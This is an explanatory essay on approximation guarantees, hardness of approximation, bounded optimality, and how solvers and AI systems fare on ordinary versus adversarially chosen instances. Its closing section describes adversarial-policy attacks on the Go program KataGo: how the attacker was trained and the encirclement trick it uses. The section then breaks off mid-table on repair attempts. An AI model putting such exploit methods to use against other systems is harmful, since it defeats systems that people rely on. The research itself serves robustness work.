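A port authority that can't compute the best patrol plan may be satisfied with one that is nearly as good. For some NP-hard problems, fast algorithms can get as close to the best answer as the user likes. For others, guaranteeing an answer closer to the best than a certain ratio is NP-hard too. How much a shortfall matters also depends on the stakes, because a plan that scores within 1% of the best can have 99% of its practical value or none.

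An approximation guarantee is a proven limit on how far an algorithm's answer can fall short of the best one. It holds for every instance, including the worst, so typical answers are often much better than guaranteed.

### Three problems with different guarantees

Suppose a ship can carry a limited weight, and there are 100 crates to choose from. Each crate has its own weight and value, and the ship could carry any one of them alone. Choosing the most valuable load is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. One exact method keeps a table of every possible total value and the lightest load that achieves it. If each crate is worth up to £10 million, measured to the nearest penny, the total can reach $10^{11}$ pence. Updating the table once for each crate takes about $10^{13}$ steps, and every extra digit in the values multiplies the work by ten.

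Rounding the values makes the table much smaller. Let $V$ be the value of the most valuable crate, $n$ the number of crates and $\varepsilon$ the fractional shortfall the user will accept. The method rounds every value down to a multiple of $\varepsilon V/n$. Each crate loses less than $\varepsilon V/n$, so a whole load loses less than $\varepsilon V$. The best load is worth at least $V$, so the loss is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its value. For a shortfall of 1%, the method rounds each value down to a multiple of £1,000 and needs about $10^8$ steps, which take a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. A shortfall of 0.1% takes ten times as long.

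No one has found anything as good for vertex cover, the problem of watching every road with the fewest guards at junctions. A simple method picks any road with no guard at either end, puts guards at both ends, and repeats until every road has a guard. If it does this 20 times, it uses 40 guards. The 20 roads it picked share no junctions, so any plan needs a different guard for each, or at least 20 guards. The method therefore never uses more than twice the smallest possible number.

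The third problem is Max-Cut. Suppose an operator has two radio frequencies and a list of pairs of transmitters that interfere if they share a frequency. The goal is to separate as many pairs as possible by assigning their transmitters different frequencies. Tossing a coin for each transmitter separates half of the pairs on average. In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that separates, on average, at least 0.878 times the largest possible number.

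Their method first gives each transmitter an arrow of length one in a space with many dimensions. A pair whose arrows are at an angle $\theta$ scores $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming, can find arrows with almost the highest total score in polynomial time. The method then cuts the space in half at random through the arrows' common starting point and assigns one frequency to each half. The cut separates a pair with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is in radians.

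If three transmitters all interfere with each other, the best arrows are 120 degrees apart, and each pair scores 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Each pair has a 2/3 chance of being separated, so the method separates two pairs on average, which is the most any assignment can achieve. The best total score is never less than the largest possible number of separated pairs, because two opposite arrows can represent the two frequencies. The guarantee comes from the smallest ratio of the chance of separation to the score, which is 0.878 and occurs at about 134 degrees.

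### Why some guarantees can't improve

An ordinary reduction doesn't show that near-best answers are hard to find. It might turn an unsolvable 3-SAT instance into a problem where some set of choices meets every condition but one, and an approximate method could easily fail to distinguish that problem from a solvable one. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, supplies reductions that create a gap. If the original instance has a solution, some set of choices meets every condition in the new problem, and if it has none, every set of choices fails at least a fixed fraction of the conditions. A good enough approximate method could distinguish the two cases and would therefore solve 3-SAT.

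In 3-SAT instances where every condition has three ways to satisfy it, random choices fail a condition only if all three ways fail, which has probability $1/8$. Guessing therefore meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even if some set of choices meets every condition.

Instances that mix short and long conditions are harder still. In *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-6 Astra to show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee 0.8734 of the best possible result on these instances. The best proved guarantee is 0.7968. Their result assumes P≠NP and the unique games conjecture (UGC), which was unproved until October 2026.

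### The unique games theorem

Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. Suppose every ship in a fleet must choose one of $R$ codebooks. For each pair of ships that communicate, a rule matches the codebooks on one ship one-to-one with those on the other. The problem is to satisfy as many rules as possible. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition.

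The problem is easy if every rule can be satisfied. Once one ship has a codebook, the rules determine its neighbours' codebooks, then their neighbours' and so on, so you only need to try each of the $R$ codebooks for the first ship. But if even 1% of the rules have to fail, this chain of deductions soon includes a bad rule, and every later choice may be wrong.

The conjecture was that for every small $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number of codebooks $R$ for which it is NP-hard to tell two cases apart: either some choice of codebooks satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules, or no choice satisfies more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means telling a fleet that can satisfy at least 99% of its rules from one that can satisfy at most 1%. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as potentially very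 hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof's main new device is a way of encoding choices so that random noise rarely changes an honest answer but exposes a large class of dishonest ones. Results from the same month disproved the exponential time hypothesis and the assumptions about 3SUM and shortest routes, so Bill Gasarch wrote on Computational Complexity that he was "1-for-4" on his favourite hardness assumptions.

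The proof settles the guarantees for vertex cover and Max-Cut, because earlier researchers had already derived their limits from the conjecture:

| Problem | Proved guarantee in polynomial time | NP-hard before October 2026 | NP-hard now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any fraction below 1 of the best value | the exact best | the exact best |
| Vertex cover | 2 times the fewest guards | any factor below about 1.41 | any fixed factor below 2 |
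| Max-Cut | about 0.878 of the most pairs | any fraction above about 0.941 | any fraction above about 0.878 |

If P differs from NP, no AI system will find a polynomial-time method that guarantees a vertex cover at most 1.99 times the minimum size. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that OpenAI also proved the approximation limit for Max-Cut directly, without using unique games.

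These limits apply to polynomial-time methods in the worst case. In 2010, Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a method for the unique games problem that takes roughly $2^{n^{\delta}}$ steps, where $\delta$ gets smaller as $\varepsilon$ does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that unique games takes anything like $2^n$ steps. An adviser may also still be able to find the best placement of guards in a particular town.

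For other problems, the limit is still unknown. In 1976, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a method for the travelling salesperson problem that guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Gasarch recounts that Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the factor by $10^{-36}$ in 2020. On a 1,000-kilometre tour, that improves the guarantee by far less than the width of an atom. Klein thinks the true limit is 4/3.

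Some problems are hard to solve even very approximately. One is finding the point of a regular grid in many dimensions that is closest to a given location. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that this is hard even if the point's distance may exceed the smallest possible by a factor that grows as a power of the problem's size.

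### What a shortfall costs

A delivery route that is 1% too long uses about 1% more fuel. But if a company's costs are 97% of its revenue, a 1% rise in all its costs cuts its profit by about a third. If the company is bidding for a contract that goes to the cheapest offer, a 1% higher price can lose it the contract.

A plan that is provably close to the best can still be useless if it exceeds a budget. Suppose a town needs at least 20 guards to watch its roads and can afford 30. The simple method for vertex cover guarantees at most twice the minimum number of guards, so it may return a plan with 40, which the town can't afford. The guarantee also depends on whether the town counts guards or unguarded junctions. If the town has 1,000 junctions and the best plan uses 500 guards, the method may put a guard at every junction, which is still only twice the minimum. But if the town wants to free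 as many junctions as possible for building work, the best plan frees 500 and this one frees none. Guaranteeing even 1% of the largest possible number of free junctions is NP-hard.

Small errors do less harm in zero-sum games. In the game with the terminal and the warehouse, the defender should guard the terminal with probability 0.75, which limits its expected loss to 0.75. If it uses 0.74 instead, an attacker who knows this strikes the terminal and gains $3 \times 0.26 = 0.78$ on average. The error adds at most 0.03 to the defender's expected loss, however clever the attacker is. In general, if an algorithm finds a strategy that guarantees a result within $\varepsilon$ of the maximin value, using it lowers the defender's guaranteed result by at most $\varepsilon$.

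Such strategies can be easy to find even when the list of options is very long. Simple learning methods, which repeatedly shift probability towards the options that have done well, reach an error of $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of options. Going from 1,000 rosters to $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ only multiplies the number of rounds by about four. The defender still needs a quick way to find a good roster in each round, and the guarantee covers only attacks in the model.

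In an all-or-nothing task, a near miss is worthless. A password with one wrong character doesn't open the account, and a disarming strike that misses five launchers can still bring retaliation. An approximation guarantee helps with such a task only if it ensures that the answer meets the threshold for success.

### Approximate equilibria

Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so an obvious fallback is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with a small $\varepsilon$. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching.

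Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou showed that $\varepsilon = 1/2$ is easy to reach. Let $i$ be any option for the first player, $j$ the second player's best reply to $i$, and $k$ the first player's best reply to $j$. The first player tosses a coin between $i$ and $k$, and the second plays $j$. Each player makes a best reply at least half the time and loses at most 1 the rest of the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching. In 2022, Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis reduced the guarantee to just over 1/3, so a player may still be able to gain about a third of the whole range of payoffs by switching.

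No known method guarantees a smaller error in polynomial time. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in 2003 that there is always an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in which each player chooses at random from a list of about $12 (\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ options, with repeats allowed. Trying every pair of lists takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps for a fixed $\varepsilon$. This grows far more slowly than $2^n$, but with 1,000 options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each list has about 8,300 entries, which makes the search infeasible.

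Several results suggest that much better methods don't exist, and the events of October 2026 affected them differently:

| What the result rules out | Original assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ | Some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time method | Still open |
| Much less than $n^{\log n}$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon$ | PPAD problems take almost exponential time | Open in the form the proof uses |
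| Much less than $n^{\log n}$ steps to find a nearly best $\varepsilon$-equilibrium | ETH | False, but a weaker assumption gives almost the same result |

Aviad Rubinstein proved the middle result in 2016. His assumption concerns the building with numbered rooms from the definition of PPAD. If the program that gives each room's neighbours has $s$ logical operations, the search for the end of a walk can be written as a 3-SAT instance of size proportional to $s$. The algorithm that refuted ETH therefore also disproves the claim that this search takes $2^{cs}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. But Rubinstein's assumption is weaker because it allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. A lower bound such as $2^{s/\log s}$ would be enough, and the new algorithm isn't fast enough to disprove that.

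The last result, by Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein, did rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Their reduction still works, and together with the Satisfiability Hypothesis it gives a slightly weaker bound.

Even a good approximate equilibrium protects a player less than a good maximin strategy. In the game with two ships and a disputed channel, "A enters and B stays out" is an exact equilibrium, but A loses 5 if B also enters. The error in an equilibrium measures how much a player could gain by switching strategies while the other player keeps to its own, so a small error doesn't limit how much the player could lose if the other player switches.

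### The dispute over very capable advisers

Some writers take results like these as evidence that no AI could become much more effective than people. The technology writer Ramez Naam suggested that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects that the AI could at least copy itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power.

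Gwern divides the wider argument into steps and thinks each one is doubtful or false. The steps are that most important tasks are NP-hard, that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, that this brings only slightly larger rewards, and that these rewards make little difference in the long run.

One reply to intractability is that an adviser only has to do better than its rivals, and small advantages add up. Judging by their ratings, the chess program Komodo would have won about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches, although neither could play perfectly. This is a good reply where success is relative, as in trade or a race, but not for tasks with a fixed threshold, such as breaking a cipher.

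Naam's side is right about agents that differ only in how fast they search exhaustively, because extra speed lets them handle only a few more choices. Better methods can let an agent handle far more choices.

A rival can also limit the advantage. In the game with two sites, even an attacker with unlimited intelligence can't do better on average than the defender's maximin strategy allows. To do better, the attacker would have to do something the game doesn't include, such as bribing the guard or finding a third site the defender never listed.

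Gwern makes a similar point, that an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can manage well if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. The port authority could likewise hire a second guard instead of looking for the best way to use one. This works for whoever controls the surroundings and can pay for the change, but the port authority can't make smugglers land where patrols are easy to schedule.

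Lance Fortnow argues from what AI already does. He uses "Optiland" to mean a world that has most of the benefits of P = NP and still has cryptography. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he did not foresee that AI models would find proofs themselves within five years. He now asks what P = NP would let people do, besides break codes, that they can't do by other means.

Fortnow's main example is mathematics, and it supports a more modest claim. A practical algorithm for P = NP would find a proof of every theorem that has a reasonably short formal one. Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity that OpenAI's models solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave them before the October release. Some of the unsolved problems may have no short proof, so the comparison isn't exact. But proofs are unusually easy to check. With a plan for a long conflict, it may be impossible to tell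 how much better another plan would have been, so the lack of obvious failures is weaker evidence there.

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that the best answers stay out of reach and that extra thinking brings smaller and smaller gains. It notes that charts of AI performance against computing time usually have a logarithmic scale. If each doubling brings the same improvement, raising spending from $512 to $1,024 helps no more than raising it from $1 to $2.

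Such charts describe how particular models perform on particular tests, and NP-hardness doesn't imply the pattern they show. For knapsack, ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the work. For vertex cover, the guarantee stays at twice the optimum no matter how much polynomial time the user allows, although the actual answers may keep improving. How fast returns diminish therefore depends on the problem. In the comments, the essay's author mostly agrees with Gwern and calls complexity a "soft limit in some circumstances".

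Complexity theory can help people decide where to put their effort. A town that insists on an answer guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.5 of the best for every possible road map now knows to stop waiting for a fast general method and study its own map instead. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far, and further than Gwern, in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Complexity no bar to AI* more sensibly treats complexity as a decent rule of thumb for difficulty, especially the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer.

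### When people are the bottleneck

An organisation may be unable to use a good method even if a computer can run it. In *Bounded Rationality, Heuristics, Computational Complexity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Bettis and Hu propose the idea of "organizational intractability" for methods of analysis that demand more time and managerial attention than an organisation has. *Organizationally Intractable Decision Problems and the Intellectual Value of Heuristics* (2017) applies this idea to a common model in which a company plans its strategy and divides its resources at the same time.

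A company with ten divisions and four possible budgets for each has 1,048,576 combinations to choose from. A computer could compare them in a moment if it knew what each would achieve. If managers had to judge them instead, at five minutes per combination, they would need about 44 years of full-time work.

This idea is an analogy from complexity theory, not a theorem about what AI can do. An adviser that forecasts the results well could ease the limit by reducing the million combinations to three for the board to discuss. It would still need facts that only the divisions know, and the board would still have to decide what it wants.

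Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on such limits, argued that people and organisations look for a satisfactory option rather than the best one. Bettis and Hu quote the rule they follow as "Search till a satisfactory solution is found." The rule saves effort, but it doesn't determine how good a solution must be to count as satisfactory.

### Bounded optimality and when to stop

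Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more exact standard in 1995. They asked which program gives the best results on a given machine, counting the effects of any delay. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the average value of what happens when program $l$ runs on $M$ in environment $E$, a bounded optimal program is

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

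A program that always finds the best action may do badly by this standard, because it may find that action too late. Finding the best program, $l^{*}$, can also be very hard, so Russell and Subramanian defined a looser version of the standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. Both versions depend on the environment. If a smuggler learns how the program saves time and creates cases that exploit it, the program may no longer be the best.

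In practice, the main question is often when to stop. Suppose a convoy has to deliver medicine as soon as possible and can't leave until it has a route. Its planning program always keeps the best route found so far:

| Minutes of planning | Travel time of the best route so far | Arrival, in minutes from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 560 | 561 |
| 2 | 540 | 542 |
| 4 | 525 | 529 |
| 8 | 515 | 523 |
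| 16 | 509 | 525 |
| 32 | 506 | 538 |

Eight minutes is the best of these times for the convoy to stop planning, because another eight minutes would shorten the trip by only six. The route it takes is at least nine minutes longer than the best one, but the medicine would arrive later if the convoy waited for a better route.

The best time to stop planning depends on the convoy's situation. If the convoy has to wait 20 minutes for a bridge to open, planning during the wait doesn't delay it, so the planner should continue until the bridge opens. If the medicine spoils after 524 minutes, only the eight-minute plan in the table delivers it in time, and all of it spoils if the planner stops at four minutes or continues to 16.

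The convoy can't see the later rows of the table in advance, so it has to estimate them from how the program has performed on similar routes. It shouldn't spend longer on the estimate than a better stopping time could save.

The same trade-off affects moral decisions. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines what a machine would have to compute to follow consequentialism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics, and finds that most of the problems are intractable. One difficulty is that the separate effects of actions don't always predict their combined effect, just as two good ingredients can spoil a salad when mixed. With 30 ingredients there are over a billion possible salads, and tasting them all at one per second would take 34 years. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows only if "perfect" means satisfying the theory in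 every case, a standard that people can't meet either. A self-driving ambulance has to choose a good enough action in time, and complexity theory can't determine which moral shortfalls are acceptable.

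## Solvers and AI systems on everyday instances and on instances an opponent chooses

Chip designers check new circuits by turning them into satisfiability instances, some with more than a million choices. Programs called SAT solvers settle many of these instances within minutes. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but instances from engineering usually have structure that solvers can exploit. An opponent can choose instances without that structure, so success on ordinary instances may be a poor guide to performance in a conflict.

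### How a SAT solver learns from dead ends

Suppose each of five ships, A to E, either sails or stays in port, under four conditions:

1. If A and C both sail, D must sail.
2. If D sails, E must sail.
3. A, D and E can't all sail.
4. B or C must sail.

A solver starts by guessing that A sails. No condition forces anything yet, so it guesses that B sails, and then that C sails. Condition 1 now forces D to sail, condition 2 forces E to sail, and this breaks condition 3.

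A simple search would undo the last guess and carry on, but a clause-learning solver first works out the cause of the failure. A, D and E can't all sail, and E must sail if D does, so A and D can't both sail. The solver adds this as condition 5. It follows from conditions 2 and 3 alone, so it holds for every solution, and it rules out 8 of the 32 combinations.

The failure did not depend on B, so the solver goes back to the point where it had guessed only A. Condition 5 now keeps D in port, condition 1 keeps C in port, and condition 4 makes B sail. E can stay in port, which completes a solution.

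The benefit is much greater in large instances. If the solver had guessed 50 unrelated ships between A and C, a simple search could reach the same dead end for each of their $2^{50}$ combinations. Condition 5 prevents this after one failure. If an instance has no solution, the learned conditions eventually contradict each other, and together they form a proof that another program can check.

This method, conflict-driven clause learning, has dominated practical SAT solving since about 2000. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will ever beat clause learning in practice.

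### A shortest tour of 85,900 cities

Solvers for the travelling salesperson problem have had similar success. In 2006, David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues proved that a tour of 85,900 points was the shortest possible. The points were places on a computer chip that a laser had to visit. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.

The proof required a lower bound that matched the length of the tour. For example, suppose there are two groups of three towns, with roads of length 1 inside each group and length 10 between the groups. A tour uses exactly two roads at each town. This rule alone gives a lower bound of 6, the total length of two separate triangles. But a tour also has to leave each group and come back, so at least two of its six roads must join the groups, which raises the bound to $2 \times 10 + 4 \times 1 = 24$. A tour of length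 24 exists, so it must be the shortest.

The solver for the 85,900 points used linear programming to compute such bounds and added rules that every tour obeys but the current solution broke. Where the rules were not enough, it split the problem into cases. This took the equivalent of about 136 years on one processor. Keld Helsgaun had already found the tour with a much faster heuristic, a method that usually gives good answers but doesn't prove how good they are, so most of the effort went into proving that no tour was shorter.

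### Where random instances become hard

Size alone doesn't make an instance hard. In the early 1990s, researchers generated 3-SAT instances at random and found that the difficulty depended heavily on the number of conditions per choice. With 100 choices and three different choices in each condition, the pattern is:

| Conditions | Conditions per choice | Average number of solutions | Instances with a solution | Typical difficulty |
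|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ | nearly all | easy |
| 427 | 4.27 | 220,000 | about half | hardest |
| 800 | 8 | $5 \times 10^{-17}$ | almost none | easier |

A random combination of choices meets each condition with probability 7/8, so $m$ conditions leave $2^{100} \times (7/8)^m$ solutions on average. This average is misleading at 4.27 conditions per choice, because a few instances have enormous numbers of solutions while about half have none.

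When there are few conditions, a solver can extend almost any sequence of guesses to a solution, and when there are many, it soon reaches a contradiction after a wrong guess. Near 4.27 conditions per variable, it may have to make many guesses before reaching a contradiction that shows an early one was wrong. This change is called a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, because it gets sharper as the instances grow.

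A solver that handles industrial instances with a million choices can fail to prove that a random instance with several hundred has no solution. In an industrial instance that describes a circuit, a few choices often determine thousands of others, a pattern that random instances lack. The number of choices is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver will succeed, unless the new instance resembles ones it has handled before.

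### What a language model can compute in one pass

A language model can itself act as a solver by reasoning in text. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each pass produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another within a single pass.

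Suppose five containers stand in a row and a crane swaps two of them at a time, 1,000 times. A person would find where the first container ends up by updating its position after each swap. A model that answers immediately has to combine all 1,000 swaps in perhaps 100 layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, in one pass, a standard mathematical model of the transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using components that check whether enough of their inputs are "on". Most specialists expect the container problem to be outside this class. If they are right, every transformer of this kind that has to answer in one pass will give wrong answers on some long enough lists of swaps.

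Written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this limit. If the model writes down the container's position after each swap, the next pass only has to apply one more swap to that position. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in P.

Their early constructions could need about $t^2$ tokens for a program of $t$ steps, because they imitated a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape to reach each piece of data. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026), which Merrill and Sabharwal co-wrote, reduced this to about $t(\log t)^2$ for three variants of the transformer, or $t \log t$ for programs that don't multiply or divide. For a program of a million steps, the old estimate is a trillion tokens and the new ones are roughly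 400 million and 20 million, ignoring constant factors.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, and a real model can make a slip at any step.

### Models that reason alone

Language models have improved quickly at planning without outside tools. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares them with conventional planners on 360 tasks written for the study, in eight domains. A separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

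| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Solved after random strings replaced all names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The renamed tasks tested whether the models relied on familiar words such as "truck" and "drive". Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse on them, although in its reasoning it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure.

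Some of the tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks to rearrange into given stacks. But the models could give any valid plan, and one is easy to find for blocks. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the stacks, moving each block at most twice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one bad push can make the goal unreachable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

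These results make an earlier dispute seem out of date. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, river crossings and stacks of blocks. The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Critics such as Alex Lawsen replied that some of the river crossings had no solution, and that listing every move for a large tower could exceed the models' output limits. When other researchers repeated the study with solvable river crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers but still struggled with towers of about eight discs.

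By the end of 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had used a small language model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the rule for choosing the next move, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers. The puzzle tested whether a model could follow a simple rule over many moves without a mistake, so it provides little evidence about problems where no efficient rule is known.

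### Models that call a solver

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without tools on the same 329 combinatorial problems, such as colouring networks and scheduling golfers into groups. With tools, a model could write Python programs and call standard solvers for up to eight rounds.

| Model | Correct alone | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
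| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet ran without extended reasoning, which helps explain its large gain. About 31% of the problems had no solution, so a program that always answered "impossible" would have outscored the model working without tools. In 72% of cases the model was right about whether a solution existed, but the solutions it gave were often invalid. With tools, it can use the solver for the search and only has to state the problem correctly. Newer models would probably score higher in both columns.

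Translating a problem into a solver's language can also introduce errors. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for 100 problems and ran the programs on 4,577 instances, with a limit of 256 seconds for each. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to write its own search method, its programs solved 63% of the instances, and 19% of the answers they returned were wrong. When it instead described the problem to Google's solver OR-Tools, its programs solved 70%, and 11% of the answers they returned were wrong.

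Asking the models for a faster program could lower their success rate, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, from 44% to 37%. The models sometimes added limits they had not proved, such as a maximum cost, and these could exclude the correct answer. When they did, even a solver that searched every remaining possibility would report a wrong answer as the best. The solver guarantees its answer only for the problem it was given, so the user also has to check that this is the right problem.

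### Models that write or improve a solver

An AI system can also write a method that other computers run on many instances. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

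Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, applied the idea to whole SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. They started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and used only that year's instances for feedback. After about 70 rounds, they tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 instances. Their best solver settled 347 within 5,000 seconds each, while the human-designed winner of the 2025 competition settled 334 on the same machines. The 4% gain is a real advance on new instances, but it is far from removing exponential growth.

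AI agents can also write a complete solver. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes a solver for a type of logic problem that an agent wrote with no human-written code. The solver is competitive on standard tests, but the agent couldn't make it produce a full proof for every instance that has no solution.

In November 2026, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, gave four agents a leading heuristic for the travelling salesperson problem. The agents improved the program using maps of up to 19,402 cities, and the researchers then tested it on larger maps. The table gives the average excess over the shortest known tours:

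| Program | 5,087 to 19,402 cities | 21,215 to 47,608 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 300 tours in its pool | 0.371% | 2.241% |
| Original, with 100 tours in its pool | 0.022% | 0.014% |
| Improved by Kimi K3 | 0.006% | 0.014% |
| Improved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.005% | 0.020% |
| Improved by GLM-5.3 | 0.008% | 0.051% |
| Improved by GPT-6 Astra | 0.003% | 0.073% |

All four agents' versions beat both original versions on the smaller maps. On the larger maps, none beat the version of the original program with one setting changed. GPT-6 Astra's version went from best to worst among the agents, mainly because of the two largest maps. All these tours would be good enough for a delivery company, but the change in ranking shows that even honest testing can mislead if later instances are larger.

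The agents did better on a simpler scheduling problem, in which every job visits the same machines in the same order. GLM-5.3 cut the average excess from 2.05% to 0.45% on new instances with 300 to 800 jobs. When the agents started without an existing program, they beat the human-designed methods on this problem but did far worse than those methods on tours, glass cutting and truck loading.

Agents also often fail to match general commercial solvers on large industrial problems. In *FrontierOR* (2026), the strongest model came within 1% of the solver Gurobi's result in the same time on only 39% of instances. On a harder subset, repeatedly improving the programs raised the success rate from 51% to 78%.

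### When someone picks the hard cases

In all these tests, average performance depends on how the researchers chose the instances. Pati and colleagues built their main set by generating harder problems and keeping only those that at least one leading model got wrong. The leading models averaged 80.5% without tools on an earlier, easier set, and the same models averaged 42.0% on this one.

Language models can also learn to produce difficult instances. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes models rewarded for producing instances that take a solver more work. After this training, a 12-billion-parameter model produced Max-Cut instances that made the solver explore 1.9 to 4.5 times as many cases as before, but its knapsack instances stayed easy.

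An opponent who knows how a solver works may not need a trained model to find instances it handles badly. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning behind clause learning needs exponentially many steps on puzzles like the one with 1,001 pigeons and 1,000 holes. A rival who can add demands to a shared timetable could hide a large puzzle of this kind in them. Even if the solver can detect that pattern, the rival can look for another weakness.

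### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence that a program can be strong on average and still have such weaknesses comes from the board game Go. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacking program played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the attacking program took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

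The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker nevertheless loses to human amateurs.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker wins by forming a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround it, and then surrounding KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It often rates its chance of winning above 99% until just before it loses the stones, so this estimate gives no warning. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

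Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs and trained new attackers against each one:

| Repair | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on examples of the trick | 56% |
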